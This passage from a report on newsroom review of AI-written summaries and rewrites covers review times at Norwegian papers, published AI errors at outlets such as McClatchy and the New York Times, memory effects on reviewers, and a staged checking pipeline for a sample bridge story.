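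Their human ratings are also hard to reconcile with a system that changed so little. Three people compared 50 summaries before and after correction, and the average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. A rise that large requires at least five of the 50 summaries to go from the lowest rating to the highest, or more of them to improve by less.

#### Why outside evidence can make a rewrite less faithful

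If the reporter misheard the 7–3 vote as 7–4, a system that finds the right figure on the council's website might correct the rewrite. The rewrite would then be more accurate but less faithful to the reporter's story, which would still be wrong.

A search can also make a correct rewrite false when the news is recent. Most web pages about the bridge might date from 2024 and give the repair cost as £9.8m. A system that relied on them could replace the correct £12.4m with the old estimate, and an editor who saw only the finished text wouldn't know the figure had changed.

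Even accurate evidence can add material that the reporter left out on purpose. For example, a newspaper may have legal or ethical reasons not to identify somebody whose name is easy to find online.

Automatic repairs should therefore use only the source. A newsroom can still run a web search, but it should pass the result to the editor as a question, such as "The council's website gives the vote as 7–3. Is the story right?"

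### What review costs in practice

There is very little published evidence on how long people take to check rewrites. The most detailed account is *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), by Christoph Trattner, a professor at the University of Bergen. Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations how long checking takes and reports that none of them had measured it. The times below are one editor's estimates. Trattner has ties to all three organisations. Schibsted Media and one of its newspapers, Bergens Tidende, help fund the research centre that Trattner directs, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with the third, Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper.

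VG, Norway's largest newspaper and also part of Schibsted, publishes about 200 new articles a day. For each one, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details. A second model checks the suggestions, then a journalist does, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. It may have rejected some correct suggestions and missed some errors, so this figure isn't an error rate.

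Bergens Tidende publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day. It doesn't let AI write them, but a model produces a short version of each finished story. The reporter checks it, followed by an editor. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, gave these estimates:

| Task | Time per story |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3–5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI version | a few seconds to 2 minutes |
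| Editor checks it | another 1–2 minutes |

If an editor would have read the story even if the reporter had written it without AI, the AI saves the reporter between one and almost five minutes a story. Across the newsroom, that adds up to between 15 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes a day. If the editor's check is extra work, the saving could disappear.

Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. Vold says hallucinations almost never occur, and the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. These figures include only the problems that people noticed. In the browser audit, where a judge compared every sentence with the article, most summaries contained something the article didn't fully support. Summaries at Bergens Tidende may well be better, but its reporters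 may also overlook small changes, such as a dropped "about", that a stricter check would flag.

Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". Johansson was talking about AI-generated content in general, while Vold was talking about summaries of stories that reporters had just finished. Summarizing may produce fewer errors, or reporters may find them faster because they know the material. Trattner's evidence can't distinguish between these explanations.

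### Who does the checking

The reporter who wrote the bridge story already knows that the vote was 7–4 and that nobody mentioned steel prices, but an editor who has never seen the story has to find each fact in the source to check the rewrite. The estimates from Bergens Tidende therefore don't apply to agency reports, which have no author in the newsroom. Checking the rewrite of an unfamiliar agency report may take an editor longer than writing a short version of the report.

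But a reporter who knows the story can also miss an error. Suppose an engineer told the reporter privately that the corrosion had definitely weakened the supports. The reporter might read "corrosion had weakened two supports" and see nothing wrong, although the published story says only "may have". Reporters can also overlook unclear references because they already know who "she" is and which supports a sentence refers to, whereas readers have only the text.

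The two checks work best when they have different purposes. The reporter should look for wrong emphasis, missing context and claims that go beyond the reporting. The editor should compare the rewrite sentence by sentence with the source, without relying on the reporter to explain what the rewrite was supposed to mean.

### Errors that got past review

A case at the US newspaper chain McClatchy shows that a check by the original reporters isn't enough. The company uses an AI tool called the Content Scaling Agent to turn its journalists' stories into versions for different audiences. In April 2026 one of its papers, the Sacramento Bee, published an AI version of a story about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. According to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in Columbia Journalism Review, one sentence conflated the experiences of different accusers. The original reporters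 had reviewed the AI version and missed the mistake.

The paper removed the sentence but didn't publish a correction, which CJR calls an apparent violation of company policy. McClatchy's head of local news, Greg Farmer, replied that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Even by the company's account, the rewrite had failed to make clear who said what, which mattered a great deal in this story.

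*Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes how reporters at the Bee learned about the tool only when an editor asked one of them to review an AI summary. Reporters at several McClatchy papers then refused to have their names on the AI versions, and many of the papers used editors' names instead and disclosed the use of AI. In September 2026 the company made deep staff cuts, and the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. A review process that depends on the original reporter and an editor is hard to keep up after such cuts.

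A New York Times story quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, but the words were an AI tool's summary of his views. In a correction that CJR reproduces, the paper admitted that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a list of such mistakes kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, confirms that Poilievre had not said the words. Searching for the quotation in a recording or transcript would have caught the error, but comparing the story with the tool's output would not have, because the output already contained it.

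Several other outlets have had trouble with AI summaries:

- Bloomberg introduced AI summaries of its own articles in January 2025. By late March, The Washington Times (2025) had found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication.
- The Daily Beast tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word summaries of news stories. Despite the experiment's safeguards, an error got through, according to Arana (2026), in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*. Summarization is also the first use of AI that The Daily Beast's *Code of Standards on Artificial Intelligence* mentions.
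- The media news site Mediaite ran a newsletter that condensed other media newsletters. It published fake quotations and credited information to the wrong outlets, according to Semafor's *Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors*. The newsletter's author said that AI played only a limited part in the work, so it may not have caused every error.

Three of the five outlets got a quotation wrong or confused who had said something, so these are errors to look for in review. The cases can't be used to estimate how often review fails, because nobody knows how many rewrites the same outlets published without a mistake, or how many mistakes went unnoticed.

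### How a wrong rewrite can mislead its reviewer

Reading a wrong version may change what a reviewer remembers about the right one. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) describes a 1974 experiment in which the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" instead of "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were also more likely to remember broken glass that hadn't been in the film.

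Made-up news can have a similar effect. *False memories to fake news* (2026) cites a study of the 2016 US election in which participants remembered false news events about both presidential candidates and were largely unaware of their biases.

AI can influence people even when they distrust it. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with product reviews, participants said they trusted other customers' reviews more than an AI summary. But the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants said it was, and it often swayed people who had marked it as unhelpful. A warning that AI makes mistakes may therefore do little to protect an editor who is already sceptical.

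None of these experiments involved journalists checking a text against its source. Unlike the people who watched the films, a reviewer can look at the source again, but a reporter who checks a summary from memory gives up that advantage. If the rewrite wrongly gives the vote as 8–3 and the reporter is slightly unsure of the count, that number may start to feel familiar.

Reviewers should read the source before they read the rewrite, and the editing software should show each sentence of the rewrite beside the source passage that supports it. For important numbers, the software can hide the rewrite's figure and ask the reviewer to enter the one from the source. This takes a few seconds and prevents a wrong figure in the rewrite from influencing what the reviewer enters.

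People may also forget which words were theirs. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) had 184 people develop ideas with and without AI and later asked them which ideas and texts they had produced on their own. According to the paper's subtitle, users "misremember" this. A newsroom should keep every version of a text and record who or what changed it, so that it can trace errors.

A newsroom can test its reviewers the same way it tests its checkers, by occasionally planting an error in a rewrite, blocking that copy from publication and seeing whether the reviewer finds it. Reviewers should know that these tests take place, and the newsroom should use the results to improve the process rather than to rank staff.

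### The full sequence for the bridge story

Before the model writes anything, the reporter marks the facts that every version must include, and a program replaces the quotation with a marker. The checks then run from the cheapest to the most expensive. The costs of the model checks come from the prices given earlier.

| Step | Cost | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A program compares numbers, dates, names and quotations with the source. | almost nothing | the 8–3 vote, the missing "about", "a third" and the altered quotation |
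| 2. A program uses a word list to find lost hedges and attributions. | almost nothing | corrosion "had weakened" |
| 3. A small checker tests each sentence and claim. | about a tenth of a cent | the steel prices |
| 4. A model judge looks for each essential fact in the rewrite. | about 4 cents for three facts | a missing warning about the supports |
| 5. The judge labels each claim, using the checklist for certainty and attribution. | about 14 cents | errors the small checker missed, such as facts joined wrongly |
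| 6. The reporter reads the rewrite beside the story. | up to 2 minutes | wrong emphasis and missing context |
| 7. An editor compares the text and headline with the source, then approves them. | 1–2 minutes | unclear wording and anything the others missed |

The first two steps should find five of the six errors before the newsroom pays for any model checks. If the text fails a step, the newsroom repairs or replaces it and starts again from step 1, so the reporter and editor never spend time on a version that a simple program could have rejected. For an agency report, a second editor has to take the reporter's place at step 6, and both editors will need more time.

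Steps 6 and 7 take far more time than the rest. In the earlier example of 1,000 rewrites, the checker let through 880, of which 14 were bad. Spending two minutes on each of the 880 would take about 29 hours. If the readers caught half of the bad ones, they would spend about four hours for each one caught. A newsroom may decide that this is too much for routine sports results, but it is well worth the time for a court report. Readers also fix problems that this calculation leaves out, such as a dull opening or a confusing sentence.

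If the council says after publication that the vote was 7–3, the outlet has to correct the reporter's article and every version made from it, including the headline, newsletter and radio script. It can do this quickly only if it has kept a list of those versions. The newsroom should also add any error a reader finds to its private test set, to see which step should have caught it.
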